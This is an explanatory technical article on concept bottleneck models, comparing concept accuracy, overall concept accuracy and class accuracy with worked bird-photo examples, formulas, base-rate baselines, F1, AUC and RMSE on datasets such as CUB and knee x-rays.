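# Concept accuracy, overall concept accuracy and class accuracy in concept bottleneck models

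## Concept bottleneck models and their three accuracies

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a machine-learning classifier that first predicts a list of properties that people have named in advance, called concepts, and then predicts a label from that list. For example, it might predict concepts such as "black bill" and "yellow breast" from a photograph of a bird, then use them to predict the species. The list is the bottleneck, because whatever the model uses from the photograph to choose a species has to pass through it.

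An ordinary image classifier goes from pixels to species through layers of unnamed numbers, so someone who doubts its answer has little to inspect. With a CBM, the same person can read the predicted concepts, notice that the bill colour is wrong, and see which species the model predicts with the right one. This matters most in fields like radiology, where the people checking the answer already think in terms of concepts such as "joint space narrowing" and "bone spur".

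Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) named these models in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, but traced the idea to 2009 systems for recognising faces and identifying animals. Neural networks without concepts soon beat those systems on accuracy. The 2020 paper introduced a simple way to turn almost any neural network into a CBM, by resizing one layer to have exactly one unit per concept and adding a training penalty that pulls each unit towards the value human annotators gave its concept. The model needs concept annotations for its training examples but not for new inputs.

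Since a CBM makes two kinds of prediction, there is more than one way to count how often it is right:

- Concept accuracy is the share of all input-concept pairs that the model predicts correctly.
- Overall concept accuracy is the share of inputs for which the model gets the entire list of concepts right.
- Class accuracy is the share of inputs whose final label is right.

The three accuracies often don't rise and fall together. In one test, Xu, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Energy-Based Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained a standard CBM on a single set of bird photographs and measured 96.4% concept accuracy, 36.4% overall concept accuracy and 75.9% class accuracy.

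### One photograph, step by step

Suppose the input x is a photograph of a Kentucky warbler. The first part of the model, the concept predictor g, is usually a large image network pretrained on other images, with a final layer of K units, one for each concept. Each unit produces a raw score, or logit, which can be any real number. The sigmoid function, σ(ℓ) = 1/(1 + e^(−ℓ)), turns the logit into a number between 0 and 1 that can be read as the probability that the concept is present. A logit of 0 becomes 0.5.

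Suppose there are only four concepts, and the photograph produces the scores below (the numbers are invented).

| Concept | Logit | Score after the sigmoid | Rounded at 0.5 | Annotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yellow breast | 2.6 | 0.93 | 1 | 1 |
| yellow belly | 2.0 | 0.88 | 1 | 1 |
| black bill | −0.2 | 0.45 | 0 | 1 |
| red wing | −3.5 | 0.03 | 0 | 0 |

The annotation column is this bird's concept vector, the list of all K concept values for one input, with 1 for present and 0 for absent. To compare the model's scores with it, they must also be converted to 0s and 1s, usually with a cut-off of 0.5. *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024), a study of CBMs on playing cards and chest x-rays, uses that cut-off in its definition of concept accuracy, and Xu and colleagues also round their predictions to 0 or 1. Here the rounded vector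 is 1100 and the true one is 1110, so three of the four concepts are right but the vector as a whole is wrong.

The second part, the label predictor f, takes the K concept scores and returns one score for each species. The model predicts the species with the highest score, so the whole model is the composition ŷ = f(g(x)). For birds, Koh and colleagues made f a single linear layer, which multiplies each concept score by a weight and adds up the results, with a separate set of weights for each species. With 112 concepts and 200 species, f has 22,400 weights, and anyone can look up how much "yellow breast" counts towards Kentucky warbler. For knee x-rays they used a small three-layer network, which makes each concept's contribution harder to read.

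The scores in the table are rounded for scoring, but the label predictor usually receives the unrounded numbers. For concept accuracy, bill scores of 0.45 and 0.02 are the same mistake, but they give the label predictor very different inputs. The model can therefore predict the right species for a photograph whose rounded vector is wrong, partly because 0.45 is close to a yes.

The form of those inputs also affects class accuracy. When Koh and colleagues gave the label predictor of a bird model sigmoid probabilities instead of logits, the species error rate rose from 19.9% to 22.4%. *Concept Embedding Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, 2022) compared a "Boolean" CBM, whose label predictor receives only 0s and 1s, with a "fuzzy" one, whose label predictor receives the sigmoid scores. On the same bird dataset, the Boolean model's class accuracy was 67.1% and the fuzzy model's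 was 73.0%, with non-overlapping 95% confidence intervals. It is unclear how much of that gap comes from each of two possible causes. Hard 0s and 1s are awkward for the usual optimisation methods, and the fuzzy model may benefit from leakage, which is information about the label that the predicted concepts carry beyond what the true concept values carry.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues proposed the concept embedding model (CEM), which lets still more information through the bottleneck. It represents each concept by a learned vector, a blend of a "present" vector and an "absent" vector weighted by the concept's predicted probability. Researchers can round and score that probability as before, so a CEM has all three accuracies, but its label predictor takes the vectors as input.

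A network that predicts concepts and labels side by side from shared internal features uses multi-task learning and is not a CBM. In the comparison by Koh and colleagues, a multi-task network had the lowest species error rate, 16.2%. Changing its concept outputs does not change its label, because the label is not computed from them. In a CBM, someone can replace the 0.45 for "black bill" with the true value and recompute the species, which is called an intervention.

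CBMs can take inputs other than images. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring What Matters* that a language model that answers fixed questions about an input, together with a rule that turns the answers into a decision, is a CBM whose concepts are the questions. Systems built to answer such questions are now called typed decision models, which Tang and Zheng (2026) define in *Typed Decision Models* as models that return a probability for each option the caller supplies and produce no free text.

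### Three ways to train the two parts

Koh and colleagues compared three training schemes, and later papers have kept their names for them.

- Independent training fits g to predict the annotated concepts from the images and, separately, fits f to predict the label from the true concept values. Once the model is in use, f receives the predictions of g, with errors that it never met in training.
- Sequential training fits g first, in the same way, and then fits f on the concepts that g predicts. This lets f adjust to the mistakes that g tends to make.
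- Joint training fits both parts at once, on the label loss plus λ times the concept loss, so that the label loss also shapes the concept scores.

The weight λ sets how much the concept loss counts in joint training. As λ approaches zero, joint training becomes ordinary network training, and nothing makes the K units represent the concepts they are named after. In the playing-card study, CBMs for poker cards reached 99.9% concept accuracy, while a network with the same architecture trained without the concept loss reached 50.25%, roughly chance level. As λ grows very large, joint training approaches sequential training.

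λ has no natural scale, so it is hard to transfer a setting from one problem to another. For birds, Koh and colleagues chose 0.01 after searching for the highest class accuracy that still kept concept accuracy high. For knee x-rays they chose 1. When they tried 0.01 on the x-rays, the model's concept scores matched the true concepts less well, and giving it the true concept values afterwards made its grades slightly worse.

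On the bird data, joint training gave the highest class accuracy of the three schemes, 80.1%, against 76.0% for independent and 75.7% for sequential training. An ordinary network trained without a concept loss reached 82.5%. Concept accuracy was nearly the same for all three schemes, at 96.9% for joint training and 96.6% for the other two. It is hard to tell from these two measures alone why joint training improved class accuracy. The joint model's concept predictions were very slightly more accurate, but joint training could also adjust the concept scores in whatever way helped predict the species.

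### The data behind the numbers

Most published CBM accuracies come from a small set of datasets. Four of them matter here:

- The Caltech-UCSD Birds dataset (CUB) has 11,788 photographs of 200 species, usually with 112 yes/no concepts for things like wing colour and beak shape, and most papers use class-level concept labels, which are the same for every photograph of a species.
- Animals with Attributes 2 (AwA2) has 37,322 images of 50 kinds of animal, with 85 concepts.
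- CelebA has about 200,000 photographs of celebrities' faces, each with 40 yes/no attributes such as "smiling".
- The knee x-rays of the Osteoarthritis Initiative (OAI) come to 36,369 in the version that Koh and colleagues used, with 10 concepts that radiologists grade and a four-level severity grade as the label.

CUB is the most widely used dataset in CBM research. Skirzyński and colleagues reviewed 123 papers on CBMs published since 2020 and found that 72 used CUB, 22 used AwA2, 21 used CelebA and 6 used the knee x-rays. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) describe CUB as the field's standard visual benchmark and object that researchers judge progress on it by concept and class accuracy, much as they would for any classifier.

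The class labels for CelebA are artificial. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues took the eight attributes that split the photographs most evenly between yes and no, wrote each face's eight answers as 0s and 1s, and read the result as a binary number. This gives 256 possible classes, and a face with the answers 00000101 is in class 5. They supplied only six of the eight attributes as concepts, to imitate a problem in which the annotators have missed some relevant attributes. A model that gets all six right still has four classes to choose between, and can narrow them down only by using other information in the picture.

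Xu and colleagues write that they follow this setting, but they describe all eight attributes as concepts. If they used all eight, their overall concept accuracy on CelebA is a stricter measure than it would be with six, since a model has to get eight concepts right instead of six. Anyone comparing CelebA figures across papers should first check the number of concepts.

The three accuracies can't be computed directly for the knee x-rays, because both the concepts and the label are grades that Koh and colleagues trained the model to predict as numbers. They reported root mean square error, which measures the typical size of an error. For the severity grade, which runs from 0 to 3, this was about 0.42 in their sequential and joint models. Computing accuracy would require rounding each predicted grade to a whole number and deciding whether a near miss counts as wrong.

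### The three formulas

Xu and colleagues define the three scores together. For N inputs and K concepts, $c_k^{(j)}$ is the true value of concept k in input j, $c^{(j)}$ is the whole concept vector of that input and $y^{(j)}$ is its true label. A hat marks the model's prediction. The symbol $\mathbb{1}(\cdot)$ equals 1 when the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

Concept accuracy counts single concepts:

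$$C_{acc} = \frac{1}{KN}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbb{1}\left(c_k^{(j)} = \hat{c}_k^{(j)}\right)$$

Overall concept accuracy counts whole vectors:

$$C_{overall} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\left(c^{(j)} = \hat{c}^{(j)}\right)$$

Class accuracy counts labels:

$$A_{acc} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\left(y^{(j)} = \hat{y}^{(j)}\right)$$

On 1,000 photographs from CUB, concept accuracy is a share of 112,000 yes/no answers, while overall concept accuracy and class accuracy are shares of 1,000. The invented warbler above adds three correct answers out of four to concept accuracy and nothing to overall concept accuracy. It adds one to class accuracy if the label predictor predicts Kentucky warbler despite the error on the bill.

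Overall concept accuracy cannot be higher than concept accuracy, because an input counts towards overall concept accuracy only when all K of its concepts are predicted correctly. With a single concept, the two are equal. Class accuracy is computed from the labels alone, so a model can in principle score high on labels and low on concepts, or the reverse.

The formulas also treat the dataset's annotations as correct. The usual CUB labels for a photograph describe a typical bird of that species, including parts that the photograph may not show.

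Koh and colleagues reported only two of these scores. They defined task accuracy as how well f(g(x)) predicts the label, and concept accuracy as how well g(x) predicts the concepts, averaged over the concepts. They also plotted the accuracy of each concept, but gave no score for whole concept vectors. Xu and colleagues reported all three scores on CUB, AwA2 and CelebA for a standard CBM, a CEM, a probabilistic variant and their own energy-based model (ECBM). The ECBM searches for the combination of concepts and label that best fits the input and each other, then rounds the result, instead of computing the concepts first and the label afterwards. Like the other models, it produces a predicted concept vector and a predicted label, so the same formulas apply.

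### Other names for the same scores

Papers use different names for these accuracies. Most of the papers above call class accuracy "task accuracy", and some authors call it "label accuracy". Saralajew and colleagues call the class accuracy of a model's own label predictor its "native" accuracy, to distinguish it from the accuracy of a probe, a simple classifier that they train afterwards on the model's frozen concept scores. Concept accuracy is also called "average" or "mean" concept accuracy. Koh and colleagues report it as an error rate, so their 3.4% concept error is 96.6% concept accuracy. Overall concept accuracy has older names from research on multi-label classification, where it is called "subset accuracy" or the "exact match ratio".

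The term "label accuracy" can mislead, because in *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) it means the average accuracy over the final task and all the concepts. The paper notes that this averaging shrinks the differences in task accuracy between models. With 112 concepts and one species label, the species would make up 1/113 of the average, so a model could get every species wrong and lose less than one percentage point.

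"Overall" is worse because readers will naturally take it to mean an average over everything. In this literature, that average is plain concept accuracy, while overall concept accuracy counts a concept vector as correct only if every concept in it is correct. Someone who takes the CBM's 36.4% on CUB for an average would conclude that the model is usually wrong about the birds' features, when it is right about 96% of the time.

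### Four images, five concepts

A small example has three bird species, P, Q and R, and five concepts. Every P has the concept vector 00000, every Q has 11100 and every R has 00111. The label predictor picks the species whose vector differs from the predicted concept vector in the fewest positions. There are four images, two of P, one of Q and one of R.

Two models share this label predictor and differ only in their concept predictors.

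| Image | Species | True concepts | Model A: concepts | Model A: species | Model B: concepts | Model B: species |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | P | 00000 | 11110 | Q (wrong) | 10000 | P |
| 2 | P | 00000 | 00000 | P | 00100 | P |
| 3 | Q | 11100 | 11100 | Q | 11000 | Q |
| 4 | R | 00111 | 00111 | R | 01111 | R |

Model A gets four concepts wrong on image 1 and none wrong on the others. Model B gets one concept wrong on every image. Each model therefore makes 4 mistakes in 20 concept predictions.

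| | Concept accuracy | Overall concept accuracy | Class accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 16/20 = 80% | 3/4 = 75% | 3/4 = 75% |
| Model B | 16/20 = 80% | 0/4 = 0% | 4/4 = 100% |

Model A's mistake on image 1 carries over to the label. The predicted vector 11110 differs from P in four positions, from Q in one and from R in three, so the label predictor chooses Q. Model B's concept mistakes don't change its labels. The vector of P differs from those of Q and R in three positions each, and the vectors of Q and R differ in four. A vector with one wrong concept therefore differs from its own species in one position and from any other in at least two. The margin is smallest on image 2, where 00100 differs from P in one position and from both Q and R in two.

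Model B is better for someone who only wants the species. Model A is better for someone who wants to rely on the list of concepts, because its list is entirely right for three images out of four, whereas Model B's list contains an error every time. Concept accuracy, the score that both papers report, does not help with this choice.

The nearest-species rule is a linear layer, like the one that Koh and colleagues used for birds. For two vectors of 0s and 1s, the number of differing positions equals the number of 1s in the first, plus the number of 1s in the second, minus twice the number of positions where both have a 1. The number of 1s in the predicted vector is the same for every species, so it doesn't affect the comparison. The nearest species is therefore the one with the highest score, where a species gains two points for every predicted concept that belongs to it and loses one point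 for every concept on its list. For the vector 11110, this gives 0 for P, 6 − 3 = 3 for Q and 4 − 3 = 1 for R, so the rule again picks Q. A trained label predictor learns its own weights and usually works from unrounded scores, but it adds up evidence in the same way.

Class accuracy can also differ when the number of concept errors on each image is the same. Suppose a third model gets images 3 and 4 completely right and makes two concept errors on each of the two P images. Its concept accuracy is again 80%, and its overall concept accuracy is 50%. If it predicts 11000 for both P images, that vector differs from P in two concepts and from Q in only one, so both labels are wrong and class accuracy is 50%. If it predicts 10010 instead, the vector differs from P in two concepts and from both Q and R in three, so both labels are right and class accuracy is 100%.

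## Concept accuracy

The usual CUB test set has 5,794 photographs, so concept accuracy on it is an average over 648,928 yes/no judgements. The 3.4% concept error that Koh and colleagues measured for their independent and sequential bird models comes to about 22,000 wrong judgements, or 3.8 per photograph. Every judgement counts equally, so a wrong leg colour lowers concept accuracy as much as missing the one marking that separates two similar species. Because the model judges every concept on every photograph, concept accuracy is also the mean of the 112 concepts' individual accuracies.

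### Concept accuracy as an estimate of alignment

Koh and colleagues justify measuring concept accuracy by its relevance to interventions. When a radiologist replaces the model's value for "bone spur" with the true one, the recomputed label is meaningful only if that unit of the model tracks bone spurs. They call this match between predicted and true concepts alignment, and estimate it by measuring concept accuracy on held-out data. A model with perfect concept accuracy on all possible inputs is aligned. If concept accuracy is low, the predicted concepts may not match the true ones, and Koh and colleagues would not expect interventions to give meaningful results.

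Nobody can test a model on "all possible inputs." In a footnote, Koh and colleagues warn that a validation set may be skewed, so that a model that has learned a spurious correlation still gets high concept accuracy. For example, if every bird with a hooked seabird bill appears over water, a model could get that concept right by detecting water.

*Concept Bottleneck Models* describes an experiment in which birds were cut out of the CUB photographs and pasted onto new backgrounds. Each species had its own kind of place in the training set, and the pairing was shuffled in the test set. Concept error on the shuffled set was about 7%, roughly twice the error on ordinary photographs. The shuffling may not explain the whole increase, because the two sets of models were trained on different pictures. Still, a validation set that kept the training backgrounds would probably have shown little of the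 increase.

### The always-absent predictor

Even on a representative test set, a predictor can reach high concept accuracy without using the photograph. Suppose a share p of all concept labels are positive, meaning that the concept is present. A predictor that always answers "absent" gets every negative label right and every positive label wrong, so its concept accuracy is 1 − p. If 10% of the labels are positive, its concept accuracy is 90%.

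Most CUB labels are negative, because many of the concepts are alternatives to each other. There is one concept for a red wing, another for a black wing, and so on, and a bird has only a few of these colours at most. Two figures from Koh and colleagues are enough for a rough estimate of p. One is the concept error e, and the other is F1, a score that depends on the true positives TP, the false positives FP and the false negatives FN:

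$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

If all counts are shares of the total, FP + FN equals e, and the formula gives TP = F1 · e / (2(1 − F1)). For the bottleneck models, e is 0.034 and F1 is 0.92, so TP is about 0.196. The share of positive labels, p, is TP + FN. If half the errors are false negatives, p is about 0.196 + 0.017 = 0.21. Koh and colleagues also report a much weaker concept predictor, with an error of 0.093 and an F1 of 0.77, for which the same calculation gives a p of 0.20.

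About a fifth of the concept labels in CUB are positive, so a predictor that always marks concepts absent scores about 80%. This estimate assumes that misses and false alarms are about equally common and that F1 was computed from pooled counts rather than averaged over concepts. The two results agree, which is some reassurance.

Koh and colleagues also mention an average class imbalance of about 1:9. This figure averages the ratios of separate concepts, so the share of positive labels across all concepts can be far from 10%, and the baseline far from 90%. For example, two concepts with ratios of 1:1 and 1:17 have an average ratio of 1:9, but 28% of their labels are positive.

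The baseline also differs a lot between concepts. Koh and colleagues kept only concepts that are present in at least 10 of the 200 species, so the rarest ones are present in about 5% of photographs. Always answering "absent" for these concepts is right about 95% of the time.

Against a baseline of 80%, the 96.6% of the bottleneck models is still a good result, since they make only about a sixth as many errors as the always-absent predictor. Scores in the low eighties are much less impressive. Saralajew and colleagues trained four versions of a CBM on CUB that differed in how they scaled the numbers behind each concept score. Concept accuracy ranged only from 81.2% to 83.6%, within about four points of the baseline. The four versions would look nearly equivalent on that measure alone, but their class accuracy ranged from 3.4% to 40.4%.

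Rare concepts cause the same problem on other datasets. *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (2025) describes a way of generating yes/no concept labels that makes them very imbalanced. Models trained on these labels easily reach high concept accuracy, even though the concepts are extremely hard to learn, as measured by AUC.

### Balanced accuracy, F1 and AUC

Balanced accuracy is the average of two rates, the share of positive labels that the model gets right (recall) and the share of negative labels that it gets right:

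$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{TP}{TP+FN} + \frac{TN}{TN+FP}\right)$$

TN is the number of true negatives. A predictor that always marks the concept absent has a true positive rate of 0% and a true negative rate of 100%, so it scores their average, 50%, however rare the concept is.

F1 is the harmonic mean of recall and precision, where precision is the share of the model's "present" answers that are correct. It leaves out true negatives, so the many easy "absent" answers do not raise a model's score. The always-absent predictor has no true positives, so it scores 0.

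Suppose a concept is present in 50 of 1,000 photographs. Model A correctly marks 30 of the 50 and wrongly marks 20 photographs without the concept. Model B correctly marks 45 of the 50 but wrongly marks 95 photographs without the concept.

| Predictor | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always absent | 95.0% | 50.0% | 0 |
| Cautious | 96.0% | 78.9% | 0.60 |
| Eager | 90.0% | 90.0% | 0.47 |

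The eager model ranks last by accuracy, below the predictor that ignores its input, but first by balanced accuracy and second by F1. The right ranking depends on the use. The eager model is better when missing a concept is harmful, as with a sign of disease. The cautious model is better when people will read the list of concepts marked as present, because only 45 of the eager model's 140 "present" predictions are correct.

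Training partly determines how readily a model predicts that a concept is present. Koh and colleagues gave the rarer positive labels more weight in the concept loss, because otherwise the model could do well by mostly predicting "absent".

*Clarity* (2026) scores CBMs from the point of view of someone reading the list of concepts a model marks as present. One part of its score is the precision of that list for each input, and an input with no concepts marked gets 0. The always-absent predictor therefore scores 0 here too. Precision doesn't measure missed concepts, so a model could do well on this part by marking only one concept per photograph that is very likely to be present.

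AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, uses the scores before rounding. It is the chance that a randomly chosen photograph with the concept gets a higher score than a randomly chosen photograph without it. For P positive scores $s_i^+$ and M negative scores $s_j^-$, with a tie counting as half:

$$AUC = \frac{1}{PM}\sum_{i=1}^{P}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\left[\mathbb{1}(s_i^+ > s_j^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathbb{1}(s_i^+ = s_j^-)\right]$$

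Suppose a model gives the concept "black bill" scores of 0.45 and 0.30 for two photographs that show one, and 0.40, 0.20 and 0.10 for three that don't. If each photograph with a black bill is paired with each one without, five of the six pairs are in the right order, so AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. But every score is below 0.5, so the rounded answers are all "absent", with 60% accuracy, 50% balanced accuracy and an F1 of 0. Rounding has removed the useful information in the scores. Moving the cut-off to 0.25 would make four of the five answers right without changing AUC.

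Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, chose AUC averaged over concepts, partly because accuracy is unsuitable for concepts that occur rarely. They were also comparing CBMs whose concept labels came from other AI models. Some of those labels were yes/no answers and others were similarity scores, so a single cut-off wouldn't mean the same thing for both. AUC avoids this problem because it needs no cut-off.

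The averaging method affects F1 and AUC but not accuracy. Pooling all the judgements before computing F1 lets common concepts dominate the score, because they supply most of the true positives. *Now You See Me (CME)* (2020), which extracts concepts from trained networks, computes F1 for each concept and then averages, so a rare concept counts as much as a common one.

The weaker concept predictor in the base-rate calculation was a set of linear probes. Koh and colleagues trained an ordinary network to predict species directly, then fitted one linear classifier per concept to its internal activations to test whether they could recover the concepts afterwards, without a bottleneck. The probes' concept accuracy was about 91%, against 97% for the bottleneck models. Their F1 was 0.77 against 0.92, a gap more than twice as large. The always-absent predictor is 80% accurate, so the probes remove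 only about half of its errors.

### When accuracy and AUC disagree

Saralajew and colleagues report concept accuracy and AUC on CUB for a standard jointly trained CBM, a CEM, and a model that computes each concept score from a single patch of 33 by 33 pixels, so distant parts of the picture can't influence that score. The figures below are for models trained and tested on instance-level concept labels, where one annotator marked each photograph separately.

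| Model | Concept accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Standard CBM | 80.2% | 64.0% |
| CEM | 79.8% | 66.6% |
| Local-patch model | 74.8% | 70.2% |

The two measures rank the models in opposite orders. The gap in accuracy between the CBM and the CEM is small enough to be noise, but the CBM and the local-patch model differ by more than five points on either measure, with standard deviations below half a point over three training runs.

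The accuracy column looks even worse when compared with the base rate. The class-level and instance-level labels disagree on about 18% of image-concept pairs, and in nearly two thirds of those the annotator marked a concept that the class-level label leaves out. Positive labels are therefore about five points more common at the instance level, where they make up roughly a quarter of the total, so a predictor that always answers "absent" would score about 75%. On this estimate, the local-patch model's concept accuracy is no better than that predictor's, and the standard CBM's is about five points better.

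But the local-patch model has clearly learned something, because its AUC is 70% and a constant score would give 50%. It scores a random photograph with the concept above a random one without it 70% of the time, against 64% for the standard CBM. It isn't clear why its rounded answers are so poor, but 0.5 may be a bad cut-off for its scores. The AUCs are all fairly low, perhaps partly because a single crowdworker labelled each photograph.

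With class-level labels, the reversal disappears for these three models. The CEM comes first on both measures and the local-patch model comes last. But a smaller reversal appears elsewhere in the same audit. A model that saw the whole image and predicted all its concepts from one shared set of features had lower concept accuracy than the local-patch model (82.5% against 90.4%) but a slightly higher AUC (84.0% against 83.2%).

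When judging the list of concepts that a person will read, it is better to supplement concept accuracy with a measure that uses the actual cut-off, such as F1 or balanced accuracy. AUC is better for judging what information the scores hold, which also matters because the label predictor usually works from the unrounded scores. In either case, the report should include the accuracy of a predictor that always marks concepts as absent, which is easy to compute.

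### One bad concept in a good average

With 112 concepts, each contributes less than one percentage point to the average. If 111 concepts have 97.5% accuracy and the last has 50%, concept accuracy is 97.1%. The drop of 0.4 points is easy to overlook, but the last concept's errors could matter a great deal if it is the one that separates two species.

Plotting the accuracy of every concept, as Koh and colleagues did, would reveal a concept with 50% accuracy. It might not reveal that the model never predicts a rare concept, because that concept can still have 95% accuracy and not stand out from the others. Each concept therefore also needs its own baseline.

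Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán (2026), in *When Do Language-Grounded Explanations Help?*, describe a model that rates a sheep's ears, eyes and nose by assigning each a state from a clinical pain scale, such as "ear flat" or "eye partly closed", and predicts the sheep's pain level from those states. Its concept accuracy over 1,941 annotated regions was 80.1%, lower than the 86.9% a constant predictor would get by always naming the most common state for each type of region.

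The model did much better than the constant predictor at finding the rare states, which suggest pain. It recognised 52.5% of rotated ears, which make up 9.1% of ears, and 58.7% of partly closed eyes, which make up 14.2% of eyes. Its recall averaged 56.3% over the seven states with enough examples, against 42.9% for the constant predictor. Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán conclude that the model gives up a little accuracy on common states to detect rare ones, and that researchers should report each concept's recall alongside its base rate.

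Their counts and recall figures also allow a separate accuracy for each type of region, and this suggests a simpler reason for the low average:

| Region | Model | Constant predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Ears | 91% | 87% |
| Eyes | 92% | 86% |
| Nose | 26% | 89% |

On ears and eyes, the model beats the constant predictor even on plain accuracy. It falls short overall only because of the nose, where it recognised just 24.3% of cases of the most common state. Noor and Gutiérrez Gaitán call the nose part of the model close to uninformative. The 80.1% average describes none of the three regions well, and a farmer using the system would want to know that its nose predictions are almost never useful.

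### Graded concepts

Accuracy also works badly for graded concepts, because it counts a near miss and a large error as the same mistake. Suppose four x-rays all have a true bone-spur grade of 3. One model predicts 2 every time, and another predicts 3, 3, 3 and 0. The first has 0% accuracy and the second has 75%, even though the second graded a severe case as normal.

Root mean square error (RMSE), the measure that Koh and colleagues used for the knee x-rays, takes the size of each mistake into account:

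$$RMSE_k = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left(c_k^{(j)} - \hat{c}_k^{(j)}\right)^2}$$

The first model has an RMSE of 1 and the second has √(9/4) = 1.5, so the ranking is reversed. Squaring makes large errors count for more, which suits a grade where being off by three steps is much worse than being off by one step three times.

RMSE is also hard to interpret without a baseline. Koh and colleagues rescaled each of their ten knee concepts to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in the training data, so a predictor that always gives the mean has an RMSE of about 1. Their independent and sequential models had an average RMSE of 0.53, compared with 0.68 for the best linear probe. The average correlation between predicted and true grades was 0.84 for the bottleneck models and 0.72 for the probe.

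"Concept Bottleneck Models" (Koh et al., 2020) started with 18 knee concepts and dropped eight, such as cysts, that were absent from at least 95% of the training x-rays. These concepts had too few positive examples to learn from, and including them made the severity predictions worse. A predictor that always answered "absent" would be at least 95% accurate on each of them in the training set.

An average RMSE can also hide a concept that the model can't predict. If nine concepts had an RMSE of 0.48 and one had an RMSE of 1.0, the average would be 0.53, the same as the published figure. That is unlikely here, because Koh and colleagues' plots show accurate predictions for each concept.

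## Overall concept accuracy

In the four-image example, Models A and B had the same concept accuracy but very different overall concept accuracy, because all of A's errors fell on one image. The gap can be even larger on CUB, where a CBM with 96.4% concept accuracy makes about four errors per photograph on average. Its overall concept accuracy would be 0% if it made four errors on every photograph, but 90% if it made 40 errors on one photograph in ten and none on the rest.

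### Hamming loss and exact match

A concept predictor performs multi-label classification, which means giving each input several yes/no answers at once, such as whether a news article covers each of several topics. Concept accuracy is 1 minus Hamming loss, the share of individual answers that are wrong. Overall concept accuracy, which is the same as exact match, is 1 minus subset 0/1 loss, the share of inputs with at least one wrong answer.

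It is easy to compute the wrong accuracy by accident. *Metrics and scoring*, in the user guide for the Python library scikit-learn, defines `accuracy_score` as subset accuracy for multi-label data. In one of its examples, the true labels for two inputs are 01 and 11, and the predictions are 11 and 11. The function returns 0.5 because only one of the two predictions matches in full, although three of the four labels are right.

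A researcher who gives this function a table with one row per photograph and one column per concept therefore gets overall concept accuracy. To get concept accuracy, they can subtract the library's `hamming_loss` from 1, or flatten the table into a single column first. For the standard CBM on CUB, confusing the two measures would mean reporting 36.4% instead of 96.4%. Lightning AI's *Exact Match* documents a separate TorchMetrics function for whole vectors.

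### What concept accuracy implies about whole vectors

Let C be concept accuracy and O be overall concept accuracy. The average number of errors per photograph is K(1 − C). Every photograph with a wrong vector has at least one error, so the share of such photographs, 1 − O, is at most K(1 − C). As explained earlier, O also can't be higher than C. Together, these give

$$1 - K(1 - C) \;\le\; O \;\le\; C$$

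Wu and Zhu (2020), in *Multi-label classification*, prove the same inequalities for a single input, in terms of Hamming loss and subset loss. For Models A and B, the bounds were 0% and 80%. B was at the lower bound, and A, at 75%, was near the upper bound.

With 112 concepts, the bounds barely constrain overall concept accuracy. At 96.4% concept accuracy, K(1 − C) is 4.03, so the lower bound is negative and overall concept accuracy could be anything from 0% to 96.4%. The lower bound is above zero only when concept accuracy exceeds 1 − 1/112, or 99.1%. Guaranteeing that half of the vectors are right requires a concept accuracy of 99.6%.

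The accuracies of the separate concepts give a tighter upper bound. A vector can be right only if every concept in it is right, so overall concept accuracy can't be higher than the accuracy of the worst concept:

$$O \le \min_k C_k$$

In the earlier example, where one concept out of 112 has 50% accuracy, that concept barely changes the average but would make at least half of the concept vectors wrong. Knowing each concept's accuracy doesn't improve the lower bound on overall concept accuracy, because the individual error rates still add up to K(1 − C).

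### Independent errors

If errors on different concepts were statistically independent, the chance of an entirely correct vector would be the product of the separate accuracies. When every concept has the same accuracy, this is

$$O = C^K = 0.964^{112} \approx 0.016$$

If concept errors were independent, overall concept accuracy could be at most 1.6%, because unequal concept accuracies with the same average would have a smaller product. The standard CBM that Xu and colleagues trained reached 36.4%, about 22 times as much, so its errors must cluster on some of the photographs.

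One possible reason is that some photographs are harder than others. Suppose a model has 99.5% concept accuracy on half of the photographs and 93.3% on the other half, and its errors within each half are independent. Its concept accuracy is again 96.4%. It gets the whole vector right for 57% of the easy photographs and almost none of the hard ones, so its overall concept accuracy is about 29%. Blur, or a branch in front of the bird, is enough to make the errors cluster in this way, even if the model hasn't learned that yellow breasts tend to go with yellow bellies.

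### When the best guess depends on the score

The answer that maximizes expected concept accuracy sometimes differs from the one that maximizes expected overall concept accuracy. Suppose that, in an unclear photograph of a bird, there is a 40% chance that neither its breast nor its belly is yellow (00), a 30% chance that only its breast is yellow (10), and a 30% chance that both are (11).

| Prediction | Expected concept accuracy | Chance of an exact match |
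|---|---|---|
| 00 | 55% | 40% |
| 10 | 65% | 30% |
| 11 | 45% | 30% |
| 01 | 35% | 0% |

The breast is yellow with 60% probability and the belly with 30%, so the best separate guesses are "present" for the breast and "absent" for the belly. But the most likely concept vector is 00, in which both are absent.

Hüllermeier, Wever and colleagues (2020), in *A Flexible Class of Dependence-Aware Multi-Label Loss Functions*, state that the marginal mode, which takes the likelier value of each label separately, minimizes expected Hamming loss, while the joint mode, the most likely vector as a whole, minimizes expected subset loss. A model that estimates the probability of each concept separately can find the marginal mode from those estimates, but finding the joint mode generally also requires information about how the concepts vary together.

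The two modes are the same vector if the concepts are independent given the photograph, because the most likely vector then consists of the most likely value of each concept. They are also the same if one vector has a probability above 50%, because each of its values must then have a probability above 50% too. With class-level labels, the species determines the vector, so the modes are the same for every photograph where one species has a probability above 50%. The best predictions for the two scores can therefore differ only on harder photographs, where no species is that likely.

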